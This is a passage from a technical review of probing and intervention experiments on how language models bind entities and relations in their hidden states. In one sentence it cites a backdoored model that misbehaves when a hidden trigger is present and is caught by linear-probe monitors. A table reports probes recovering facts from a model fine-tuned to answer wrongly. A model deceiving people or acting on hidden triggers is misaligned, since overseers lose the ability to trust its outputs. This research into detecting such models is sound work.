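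Barez and colleagues now advise researchers to use the least expressive probe that works, and to be cautious if only a non-linear probe succeeds. They cite a 2025 result in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen algorithm. The advice is sensible, but the voting head shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to a probe's expressiveness. Expressiveness depends on which operations the probe can perform, and one multiplication is enough to produce some relations.

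### Counting the effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by how far a probe can compress the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob. A good probe shortens the message, because labels to which it assigns high probability take few bits. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to describe it.

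In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after each block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

where p_i is the probability given by the probe after it has trained on the first i blocks.

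Suppose we send 100 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 10, 40 and 50. The first block takes 10 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take about 13 and 4 bits, for a total of 27. With different hidden states, the probe might still give each label a probability of 0.5 after 10 examples but reach the same 0.95 after 50. The labels would then take 54 bits, twice as many, even though the final accuracy is the same.

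A second version, variational coding, charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ_i log₂ p(label_i | hidden state_i) ]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term grows as the probe needs more precise or unusual weights, and the second is the code length of the labels.

Codelength and accuracy differed most clearly on the control task for parts of speech. Using ELMo's word vectors without context, a large probe got 96.3% of the arbitrary tags right and 93.7% of the real ones, but the online code was 302,000 bits for the arbitrary tags and 173,000 for the real ones. The arbitrary tags were therefore much harder to learn, although accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode them better. Codelength was also more stable, since changing the random seed reversed the order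 of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy but not by codelength.

Voita and Titov also tested relations between words or phrases. The table compares ELMo's first layer with the same layer of a network that has ELMo's trained word vectors but random weights above them. Codelengths are for online coding, in thousands of bits.

| Relation | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code, trained | Code, random | Code, no context |
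| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of grammatical link | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Role in an event | 91.9% | 84.4% | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 60 |
| Type of relation between two nouns | 75.2% | 69.1% | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

For grammatical links, the trained network is less than four percentage points more accurate than the random network, but the random network's code is 43% longer. For phrases that refer to the same thing, the random network is more accurate than the word vectors without context (90.7% against 89.9%), but its code is longer.

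The two versions of the measure usually agreed, but not on the relation between two nouns, where ELMo's second layer scored slightly better under online coding and the first scored better under variational coding. This dataset had only 6,851 training examples, so small differences in codelength probably call for caution when labelled data are scarce, as they often are for relations.

Codelength does not solve the problem of the two votes. A bilinear head would learn to multiply the votes from a handful of examples with a single weight, so the code would be very short, while a linear probe could hardly compress the same labels. A short code is good evidence that a particular kind of probe can easily get the relation from the hidden states, but the probe may still be computing the last step itself.

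### Variables behind the text

Another approach is to ask what the model could have gained from learning a relation. Text often has causes that don't appear in it. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) propose probing for these hidden variables and separating what the language model learned about them from what the probe learned.

One experiment uses an artificial world with fully known rules. A robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid by following a program of 6 to 10 commands, such as "move" and "turn left". Each training text shows the first grid, the last grid and the program, but none of the grids in between. A model that worked out the missing grids could predict the program better. For instance, if the robot is one square short of its destination before the final command, that command is probably "move". The probe is trained to read the missing grids from the model's hidden states.

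A probe could also learn to run the programs itself. To control for this, Jin and Rinard train another probe on the same language model, but with labels from a world M′ in which the commands have different meanings. For example, "move" and "turn left" might be swapped. A probe that simulates the programs by itself should learn M′ as easily as the real world, M. If probes do better on M, the language model must have contributed something.

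Let A(X, Y) be the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on world Y, using a language model trained on world X. The contribution of the language model's training is

A(M, M) − A(M′, M)

but measuring this directly would require training a second language model. Jin and Rinard prove that it is positive whenever A(M, M) is greater than A(M, M′), provided that M′ is a fair baseline:

A(M′, M′) ≥ A(M, M)

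A(M, M′) ≥ A(M′, M)

The conclusion follows from the second condition because A(M, M) > A(M, M′) ≥ A(M′, M). The first condition gives the same conclusion with the two worlds exchanged. If programs use "move" and "turn left" equally often, the swapped world should meet both conditions by symmetry, since it differs from the real one only in which word has which meaning.

Jin and Rinard also divide the missing grids into those that the training texts settle and those that remain open because several sets of rules would explain the texts equally well. Training the probe on the first group and testing it on the second shows whether the model's hidden states extend the rules to new situations. Jin and Rinard found evidence that the model had learned the intermediate grids and that its hidden states generalised to new sequences of commands.

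A similar control would help in the voting example. Suppose each hidden state stored one person's votes on two proposals. A bilinear head could learn to predict whether Mary's vote on one proposal matches John's vote on the other, a comparison that would be of no use to the model. If the head learned this as easily as it learned whether they agree on the same proposal, its success at detecting agreement would not be evidence that the model had compared their votes.

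The method is hard to apply to ordinary text, because nobody knows all the causes of a news article and it is unclear what English would look like if its parts of speech worked differently. It is better suited to invented data, such as the family trees that Kim and colleagues used. Even there, a positive result shows that training put information the probe can use into the hidden states, but not whether the model uses that information when it answers.

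### Harding's three conditions

Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for an internal state that stands for something and helps explain what the system does. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, looks for internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world and interact in processes that serve a task.

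Arguments about what a successful probe shows usually start with the notion of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. A probe with 90% accuracy does not meet that standard. A weaker notion based on entropy requires only that the state reduce uncertainty. It also allows for error, whereas a state cannot carry false information in Dretske's sense.

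Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into three conditions that researchers can test:

- The hidden states carry information about the property.
- The system uses this information to perform a task.
- The hidden state for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats the conditions on information, use and misrepresentation as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. The conditions on information and use apply to a model's hidden states across many inputs, because a single vector means little without a way to decode it. The condition on misrepresentation applies to the hidden state for one input.

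Suppose a probe is trained to read who pushed whom from a language model's hidden states, while the model's task is to answer "Who did the pushing?" The probe meets the information condition if its loss on new sentences is low enough, but probing alone can't establish more than that.

To test use, a researcher changes a hidden state h into h′ so that it no longer settles who did the pushing. Harding requires two things of this change. Every plausible probe g for the relation must become less certain, and probes g_Y for other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before:

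H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(h′)) ≈ 0

The model's answer should then get worse in the expected way. If the model gave "Mary" a probability of 95% and "John" 5% before the change, both should move towards 50%. If it started to answer "Paris" instead, the change would probably have damaged something else.

A probe is plausible if it could stand in for the way later layers read the information. Harding provisionally suggests restricting plausible probes to linear ones and to the smallest that succeed. The plausibility criterion helps with the dispute over capacity by separating two uses of a probe. A simple probe is useful for finding layers where a relation is easy to read, even if the model reads the relation in some other way. But a probe used to predict the effect of an intervention should resemble what the later layers can compute. Attention compares positions with a bilinear form,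 so a bilinear probe may be a reasonable stand-in.

The two votes meet the information condition, because a bilinear head can decode agreement from them. But nobody could carry out the test of use on those hidden states, because making the product uncertain requires making at least one vote uncertain, and the change has to preserve the votes. If the model had also stored the product separately, a researcher could remove it without changing the votes. Harding's framework therefore gives a principled reason not to say that the model represents agreement when it has stored only the votes.

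To test for misrepresentation, a researcher needs a case where the model fails, such as when it reads "John was pushed by Mary" and answers that John did the pushing. The researcher would change the hidden state until plausible probes decoded Mary as the pusher, again leaving other properties alone. If the answer improved, the original state had probably misrepresented the relation. A wrong label from the probe is not enough evidence, because the probe may be wrong. Hidden states that carry no information about the relation do not misrepresent it.

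Whether a system uses the relations that a probe reads also depends on what counts as the system. In the company-link system of Niu and colleagues, the forecasts depend on the relation head's scores, so the whole system may well use the links. This would not show that Qwen3 uses them when it writes about the same companies.

### Whether a representation has to be used

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that the system's operations respond to. This distinction gives a reason to require that the model use the relations a probe finds. A hidden state could gain dimensions without the model gaining any operation that uses them. A probe might then find distances that match a parse tree perfectly even though no later layer responds to those distances.

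A causal effect alone does not show that a state represents a feature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which can guide a walker or soak up spilled milk. Only the first use depends on what the map shows about the streets. Yetman proposes four conditions for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these as jointly sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary, so a state that fails one could still be a representation.

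Yetman also objects to defining use by a single task. Having a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any point in the city to any other, not just from one station to one shopping centre. Similarly, if removing the relation "Mary pushed John" from the hidden states did not affect the next word of a story, the model might still need that relation to answer a later question. One such result is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the relation.

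The objection to the misrepresentation condition is less convincing. Yetman describes a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways will do fine, so misrepresentation need not cause failure. But the map still misrepresents the other streets, and Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The example is a better objection to Harding's test, which relies on an improvement in the output and would miss errors that don't affect the task.

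Some philosophers place more weight on how a representation is produced than on how it is used. On this view, a model might represent a relation that it computes but never uses. For some practical purposes, it hardly matters whether the model uses the representation. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with a model trained to behave badly when a hidden trigger was present. Simple linear probes detected the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Such a monitor only has to be reliable, as does a relation head used to find links in the news.

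The consensus in 2026 is stricter for claims about how a model works. Barez and colleagues accept probing as a way to establish that information is present, compare layers and suggest hypotheses. They reject it as evidence that the model uses the information, and reject low accuracy as proof that the information is missing. In intervention experiments, if removing a relation changes the answer as predicted, this supports the claim that the model used it. An unchanged answer is inconclusive, like low probe accuracy, because the model may not have used the relation or may have a second copy elsewhere.

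## Intervention experiments in which answers follow the probed relation

Researchers test whether a language model uses a relation that a probe can read by editing the model's hidden states and checking how its answer changes. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and a probe can read which person goes with which country. If the model relies on the same information, an edit that makes the probe pair Alice with Thailand should also change the model's answer about where Alice lives from Paris to Bangkok.

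As in Harding's test of use, the answer has to change as predicted, to "Bangkok" rather than "Rome". Any large enough edit can disrupt the later calculations, so researchers also repeat the experiment with an equally large edit in a random direction. If the random edit does not change the answers and the targeted edit changes them as predicted, the answers depend on something in the targeted direction.

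### Two people and two countries

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses texts like this one to study binding. A model can learn in training that Paris is the capital of France, but nothing in its weights links this Alice to France, so the link has to be in the hidden states. Those states must record more than the four words, which would be the same if Alice and Bob swapped places.

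Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vector of each word:

state at "Alice" = vector for Alice + e₁

state at "France" = vector for France + a₁

state at "Bob" = vector for Bob + e₂

state at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + a₂

To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country whose tag has the same number as Bob's.

They first tested this on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by copying hidden states between texts. When they replaced the states at "France" with those of a country from another text, the model's answers placed Alice in the new country and still placed Bob in Thailand. They held the states at the other words fixed, so the edit could affect the answer only through what the model read from the edited position. In a second test, they altered the position information so that the two names seemed to have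 swapped places. The answers barely changed, which means the model was not just matching each name with the nearest country.

A more precise edit swaps only the tags. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the state at the first country from the state at the second, and averaged the difference over many texts with different countries. The vectors for the countries themselves cancel out, leaving a₂ − a₁. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" swaps the two countries' tags. The same method works for the people.

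| Edit | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

An answer counts as correct if it matches the original text. The score compares only the countries in the text, so a model that had merely lost track of who lived where would score about 50%. A score near zero means that the answers switched to the other person's country. The double exchange is the most convincing result because it changes more of the hidden states than either single exchange but restores the right answers, as expected if the answers depend on matching tags.

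The tags also work outside the task they come from. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and about 30% for random ones. The edits worked better in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that the model solves with a different mechanism.

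It is less clear what the tags stand for. They could mean "first" and "second". The test with altered positions doesn't rule this out, because the model could assign each tag when it reads the name and keep it afterwards.

### From tags to written statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024; published at ICLR 2025) built a relation probe on this mechanism in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. The probe uses hidden states from Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2, to turn a text about two people into statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

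The probe first looks for words of four kinds: names, countries, foods and occupations. For each possible value, such as "Italy", it has a direction, calculated by averaging the hidden states for that value and subtracting the mean over all values of that kind. At each token, the probe picks the value with the highest dot product, or none if all are below a threshold. Then, for every country, food or occupation it has found, it chooses the name with the highest binding score:

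d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

This is a bilinear form like those used in other relation heads, but its weights don't come from labelled pairs. Feng and colleagues moved the tags in a two-person text to their midpoints, so that the model's answers about who lived where were guesses. They then nudged the name's state in a direction x and the country's state in a direction y, and measured how much the two nudges together raised the probability of the right answer. Second derivatives extend this measurement to all directions and give a matrix that describes which tags match. U holds the 50 strongest of the matrix's 5,120 directions, and S holds their strengths.

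Deriving the weights this way partly addresses the worry that the bilinear head, rather than the language model, computes the relation. The head still compares the two states, but along directions in which a match affects the language model's answers.

To check the 50 directions, Feng and colleagues took a text about three people and swapped only the part of the hidden states along those directions between two of them. The two people's countries swapped in the model's answers, although the directions came from texts about two people. Random subspaces of every size failed to swap the countries. A subspace fitted to swap the first two people also failed when the researchers used it on the second and third.

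They then compared using the probes with asking the model directly. The score is the number of statements in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. A method that found every word but assigned them all to one person would score 0.33.

| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
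| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish after the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Stories in Spanish, model fine-tuned to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes trained only on the templates, so their scores on stories and translations are impressive. Telling a model to answer the opposite is a fairly mild test, because the model still needs the facts to work out an opposite. The fine-tuned model is a better test because its training rewarded wrong answers. Even there, the probes recovered most of the statements, though they got all six right in only 9% of the texts. Apparently a model can bind correctly and still answer wrongly if a later step in the calculation changes the answer.

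### A grid of entities and relations

The tags pair a name with an attribute, but most texts contain several relations for each entity. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, asked how a model keeps these apart. Their texts describe three entities with four attributes each, as in this example about cities:

| | 1. Born in | 2. Lives in | 3. Loves | 4. Dislikes |
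| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2. Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| 3. James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

GPT-4o-mini turned each table into a short story, producing 1,000 stories for each of five topics. Every attribute was a single token. Each attribute was labeled with the order numbers of its entity and its relation, so "Berlin" was labeled (2, 2).

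Dai and colleagues took the hidden state h at each attribute from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions along which the hidden states and the labels vary together most strongly. The resulting matrix W gives each attribute a position W h in a small subspace. Two to five directions, out of 4,096, were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. Plotted along the first two directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with one axis for the entity and the other for the relation.

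A regression can fit a lot of noise when each hidden state has this many numbers. On its training data, an unrestricted linear regression on 12,000 attributes would account for about a third of the variation in random labels. Dai and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis with random order numbers as a baseline, and they report near-perfect fits only for the real order numbers.

**Moving a word across the grid.** The next experiment asks whether the model uses these positions. It moves an attribute towards a target point p with the edit

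h* = h + α Wᵀ (p − W h)

where W h is the attribute's present position and α sets the strength. Dai and colleagues tried 10,000 target points on attributes from 50 texts. Each time, they asked the question to which the moved word was the right answer and recorded its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the word's probability. The logit was highest when the word was in its own cell and fell smoothly as it moved away. (The appendix gives α as −0.4, which in this formula would push the word away from the target, so there is probably a misprint.)

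This shows that the model recalls a word best from the word's own cell, but not that moving "Berlin" to the cell for Gary's birthplace makes the model answer "Berlin" when asked where Gary was born. That result would be the closest parallel to exchanging tags.

Dai and colleagues also edited the relation and person numbers at tokens in the question. For a text in which Sean lives in Perm and Jose in Berlin, the question was "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to infer the relation from "Perm" and the person from "Jose". They raised the relation number at "Perm" by one step, which should change the answer from the city where Jose lives to the one Jose loves. They made similar edits to the person number at "Jose" and to both numbers at the last token. In both models, the logit of the original answer fell and that of the answer expected after the edit rose.

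One would expect these results if the model combined the two numbers to find a cell. But they are given as changes in logits, so it is hard to tell how often the answer itself changed. Dai and colleagues also chose the strength of the edits by a search. They used oddly phrased questions rather than direct ones such as "Jose is now living in?" because a model can answer direct questions by finding the same phrase in the text and copying the next word. The model may therefore rely less on the grid when answering ordinary questions.

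**The random-direction control.** Dai and colleagues also disturbed the positions without aiming at any particular cell:

grid edit: h* = h + α Wᵀ W h

random edit: h* = h + α W_randᵀ W h

As α grew, the grid edit sharply reduced the number of right answers, while the random edit had little or no effect. This is good evidence that the grid directions matter more than arbitrary ones. But the two edits are equally large only if W and the random matrix have the same scale, and a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is unlikely to affect anything the model uses. *A Bag of Concepts?* uses stricter controls that would be worth trying on the grid, such as directions fitted to shuffled labels or to a person who is not in the sentence.

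### Transfer to other texts

If the grid were the same everywhere, a matrix W learned from stories about cities would also read the order numbers in stories about jobs. It did so with mixed success, depending on the pair of topics. Dai and colleagues then shifted the hidden states before applying W:

shift = mean state in the first topic − mean state in the second topic, for the same cell

With the shift, the predictions improved, and they conclude that the grids differ mainly in where they sit in the space.

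As written, though, the formula has a separate shift for each cell, so choosing the right shift requires knowing the attribute's cell, which W is supposed to predict. Dai and colleagues find partial support for the idea that the shifts contain information about the order numbers. A single shift for each pair of topics would be a fairer test.

Transfer within a topic is more convincing. A matrix learned from stories that mentioned the attributes of the second and third entities in a different order, or left some out, still predicted the numbers in the original stories with an R² of about 0.8. R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. It was about 0.95 for each of 13 other arrangements of entities and relations.

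The grid also did well on a test from the work on propositional probes. Each text in the test gives the genders of two people identified only by occupation, such as a nurse and a CEO, and some texts contradict the usual stereotype.

| Method | Text fits the stereotype | Text contradicts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model | 100% | 56% |
| Propositional probes | 93% | 83% |
| Grid | 95% | 94% |

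Dai and colleagues estimated the first two rows from published bar charts. They also trained their matrix on the same sentence pattern, with different words, while Feng and colleagues' binding directions came from another pattern. This difference may explain some of the lead.

### Meaning or order of mention

The regression would also succeed if the hidden states contained something else that correlates with the order numbers. This is not much of a problem for entities, because the stories use randomly chosen names and no particular name is tied to "first", but it is a serious problem for relations. In all the examples that Dai and colleagues give for cities, birthplace is relation 1 and the disliked city is relation 4, so a probe that detected the meaning of "born in" would predict the number 1 perfectly without any information about order.

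The tests with reordered stories don't settle whether the order comes from the hidden states or the labels, since each relation keeps its number. The grid's neat appearance doesn't settle it either. If the hidden states formed four separate clusters, one per relation, a linear map could usually place them in any order the labels specified. Dai and colleagues found that the regression fits 1, 3, 9, 27 nearly as well as 1, 2, 3, 4, and take this as a sign that the states preserve order. A scrambled sequence such as 2, 4, 1, 3 would be more informative, because an equally good fit would mean that the order comes from the labels.

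Dai and colleagues test whether the subspace contains meaning by using new stories in which some relations are similar. In one version, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The other two versions put the break after the first or the third job. Jobs with similar relations had similar positions in the subspace, and the groups changed with the version. The three versions should look the same if the subspace contains only order, so Dai and colleagues conclude that it also contains meaning.

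That seems right, but it is unclear how much meaning is involved. The similar relations are always next to each other in the text, and a word such as "but" or "yet" usually marks the break. The positions might reflect only whether Bob likes the job. Stories that alternate between liked and disliked jobs would help separate these possibilities.

The propositional probes show a similar mixture. Feng and colleagues tested them on texts that mention Alice and Bob, then say where "the latter" lives and then where "the former" lives. The probes got 44% of these texts right, whereas guessing would get 25% and pairing people with places by order alone would get none.

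*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that answers follow the encoded order of facts. Zhou gave models lists of four facts, such as who eats what, and recorded the hidden state at the end of a question about one of them. Zhou then computed the average change in hidden state from questions about the first fact to questions about the second. Adding this vector to the hidden state for a question about the first fact of a new list should make the model give the second fact's answer. Across all pairs of facts, such vectors produced the predicted answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length did so in at most 0.01% of cases.

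Zhou also separated the order of facts from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, the state after a question about Carol was closer to the pattern for "second" than to the pattern for "third" in at least 96% of cases. A vector learned only from "eats" worked almost as well for other relations as vectors learned from those relations, which is hard to explain if the vector encodes what the relation means.

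The two accounts are hard to combine. On a regular grid, the effects of changing the person and changing the relation should add, but Zhou reports that they don't. However, Zhou measured the state at the question, while Dai and colleagues found their grid at the attributes in the text, and a model could organise its states differently in those two places.

On a third account, models use several methods at once. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) copied the last hidden state from one text into another, choosing the texts so that each method would give a different answer. For example, the state might come from a question about Ann, who is second in her text and loves pie. In the receiving text, Ann is first and loves ale, Joe is second and loves jam, and Pete loves pie. The model should answer "jam" if the state holds Ann's original position, "ale" if it holds her name,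 and "pie" if it points directly to the answer word.

In lists of 20 groups with three items each, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the name and the direct pointer accounted for much of the rest. A formula combining all three matched the probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds separate components for order and word identity in the vectors that attention compares.

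This is probably the best account for longer lists. It also means that order should work best in texts about three entities, like those of Dai and colleagues.

### Stories written by a model, and models of 8 billion weights

The edits are stronger evidence than decoding alone that the model uses the relation. If the probe had computed the relation itself instead of reading it from the hidden state, there would be no reason to expect that moving the state along the probe's directions would change the model's answer, let alone to the predicted one. But an edit shows only that the model can use the information this way. The model may have other ways of reaching the same answer, and the edited directions may encode information besides the relation they are labeled with.

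It is also uncertain how far the grid extends beyond the stories. GPT-4o-mini wrote them from tables with clearly separated entities and relations, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such texts may miss much of the variety of human writing. They tried the regression on Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with marked relations, where it predicted the order numbers better for documents that resembled the training documents. They tested only decoding, so there is no evidence yet that the edits change answers about ordinary documents. Zhou's vectors worked less well in short paragraphs with unrelated sentences in between, with success rates of 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0% in the three models.

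Both models in the grid study have about 8 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models. Binding of some kind very likely carries over to larger models, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, and Feng and Steinhardt's tags became more reliable with size. Testing whether this binding takes the form of a grid would require repeating the edits on those larger models.

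## Intervention experiments in which decoding and use come apart

In other experiments, researchers change or remove something that a probe can read, and the model's answers hardly change. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The hidden state contains a copy of the information that the model doesn't use for that answer.
- The probe's direction only correlates with the direction the model uses.
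- The edit is too weak.
- The model can get the same information by a backup route.

Of the four explanations, only an unused copy would mean that the model ignores what the probe reads, so a good experiment has to make the other three unlikely.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's final hidden states and measured how well the model still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and kept training new probes on what was left and removing their directions until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

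| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
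| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal. Removing part-of-speech information lowered this by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although probes could read the boundaries fairly well. Across these five properties and a finer set of part-of-speech tags, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, but six properties are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

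The type of grammatical link is the closest of these properties to a relation, but its result is the hardest to interpret. BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful as removing the 738 that the probes relied on.

The result for phrase boundaries partly reflects an easy task. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT mostly had to copy it, which takes little grammar. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT predicted 57.7% correctly. Removing information about the starts and ends of phrases then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. With the word hidden, phrase boundaries also mattered most in the middle layers. BERT may therefore use this information partway through its computation and retain it in the final layer, where a probe can still read it.

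### Two characters in one hidden state

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey found a copy that Qwen3-32B uses for some questions and not for others. They prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They trained a probe to predict the trait of every character described so far, using the hidden state at each full stop from layer 45 of 64.

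At a full stop in Bob's description, the hidden state might contain Alice's trait as well as Bob's, and a probe needs some way to keep the two apart. This probe has several linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that decides which slots to use:

α = softmax( R_eᵀ h )

p = softmax( Σ_k α_k W_kᵀ h )

Here h is the hidden state, R_e is the router for the e-th character in the prompt, and α_k is the weight the router gives to slot k. The matrix W_k turns the hidden state into a score for each of the 15 traits, and p holds the predicted probabilities. All characters share the same W matrices.

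Suppose Alice comes first and Bob second. In Bob's description, the router for the second character might give slot 1 a weight of 0.9, while the router for the first character gives slot 2 a weight of 0.9. The probe then reads both traits from the same vector, using mostly W_1 for Bob's and mostly W_2 for Alice's.

Although the training didn't specify what any slot was for, one slot came to specialise in the character being described and another in the character just before. With one slot, the probe predicted 29.7% of the traits correctly, compared with about 7% for guessing. Two slots raised this to 47.0%, and four to 56.3%. The average is modest because it includes characters from much earlier in the prompt, whose traits were mostly hard to read. The probe was almost perfect on the current character and did well on the previous one. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only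 0.11, so the model stores the same trait in different directions depending on whether it belongs to the current or previous character.

**Questions about order and conflict.** To find out what the copy is for, Bogdan and Lindsey gave the model lists describing six characters, with sentences such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave", and asked who came after Alice. In a second version, Alice and Carol swap places, so the right answer changes from Bob to David.

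Copying the attention keys and values for the sentences about Bob and David from the second version into the first made "David" more likely and "Bob" less likely. Those sentences have the same words in both versions, so the copied vectors differ from the ones they replaced only in what they encode about the preceding text. Keys had more effect than values, which suggests that the model finds Bob by searching for a position where the previous character is Alice.

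Another question was whether any neighbours in the list have opposite traits. Here Bogdan and Lindsey steered the hidden state at "cool", in Bob's sentence, with

0.1 × ( mean state after an uncool character − mean state after a tall character )

This steering should make Bob's predecessor look uncool and so create a conflict with Bob. It made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely. Steering the input to the MLPs produced the effect, but changing the keys and values did not. The MLPs at Bob's position therefore probably compare the two traits before the model reaches the answer.

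**Questions about one character.** Copying Alice's sentence from a list in which she is tall into one in which she is funny made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether anyone in the list was tall. Copying Bob's sentence, which carries the previous character's trait, had almost no effect. The pattern was the same when the model had to name the tall character.

These null results are unusually informative because the same kind of copying did change the answer about order, so a weak edit is unlikely to explain them. The conflict test also shows that the model can use the previous character's trait at Bob's position. The best explanation is that the model contains a copy it does not use.

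The evidence that the model cannot use the copy for retrieval is weaker. In both retrieval tests, Alice's own sentence was still in the text and contradicted the edited copy, so the model may have relied on the original instead. Blocking attention to Alice's sentence would show whether the model then uses the copy. The retrieval questions also came after the list, so unlike the conflict question, which came before it, they could not influence how the model processed Bob's sentence.

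Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences that put two bindings on one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." When asked what one of the two people prepares or consumes, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence. These results fit the idea that the second slot can't support ordinary retrieval, but the test measured only answers, so the failures may have another cause. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models tested, mostly succeeded, so the limit does not apply to all language models.

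### Roles inside and outside the workspace

A probe can also read much more from a hidden state than the model can easily report in words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a hidden state that supports such reports. For each layer they computed an average matrix of slopes:

J = mean( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t )

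J is the average rate at which the final-layer state at position t′ changes with the state at position t, taken over 1,000 texts and all positions t′ from t onwards. Hernandez and colleagues used similar rates to decode facts, but calculated them separately for each relation. Multiplying J by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "lemon" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "lemon" now or later.

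The workspace part of a hidden state is the closest approximation to it that uses a positively weighted sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small shared store makes information available to many brain processes.

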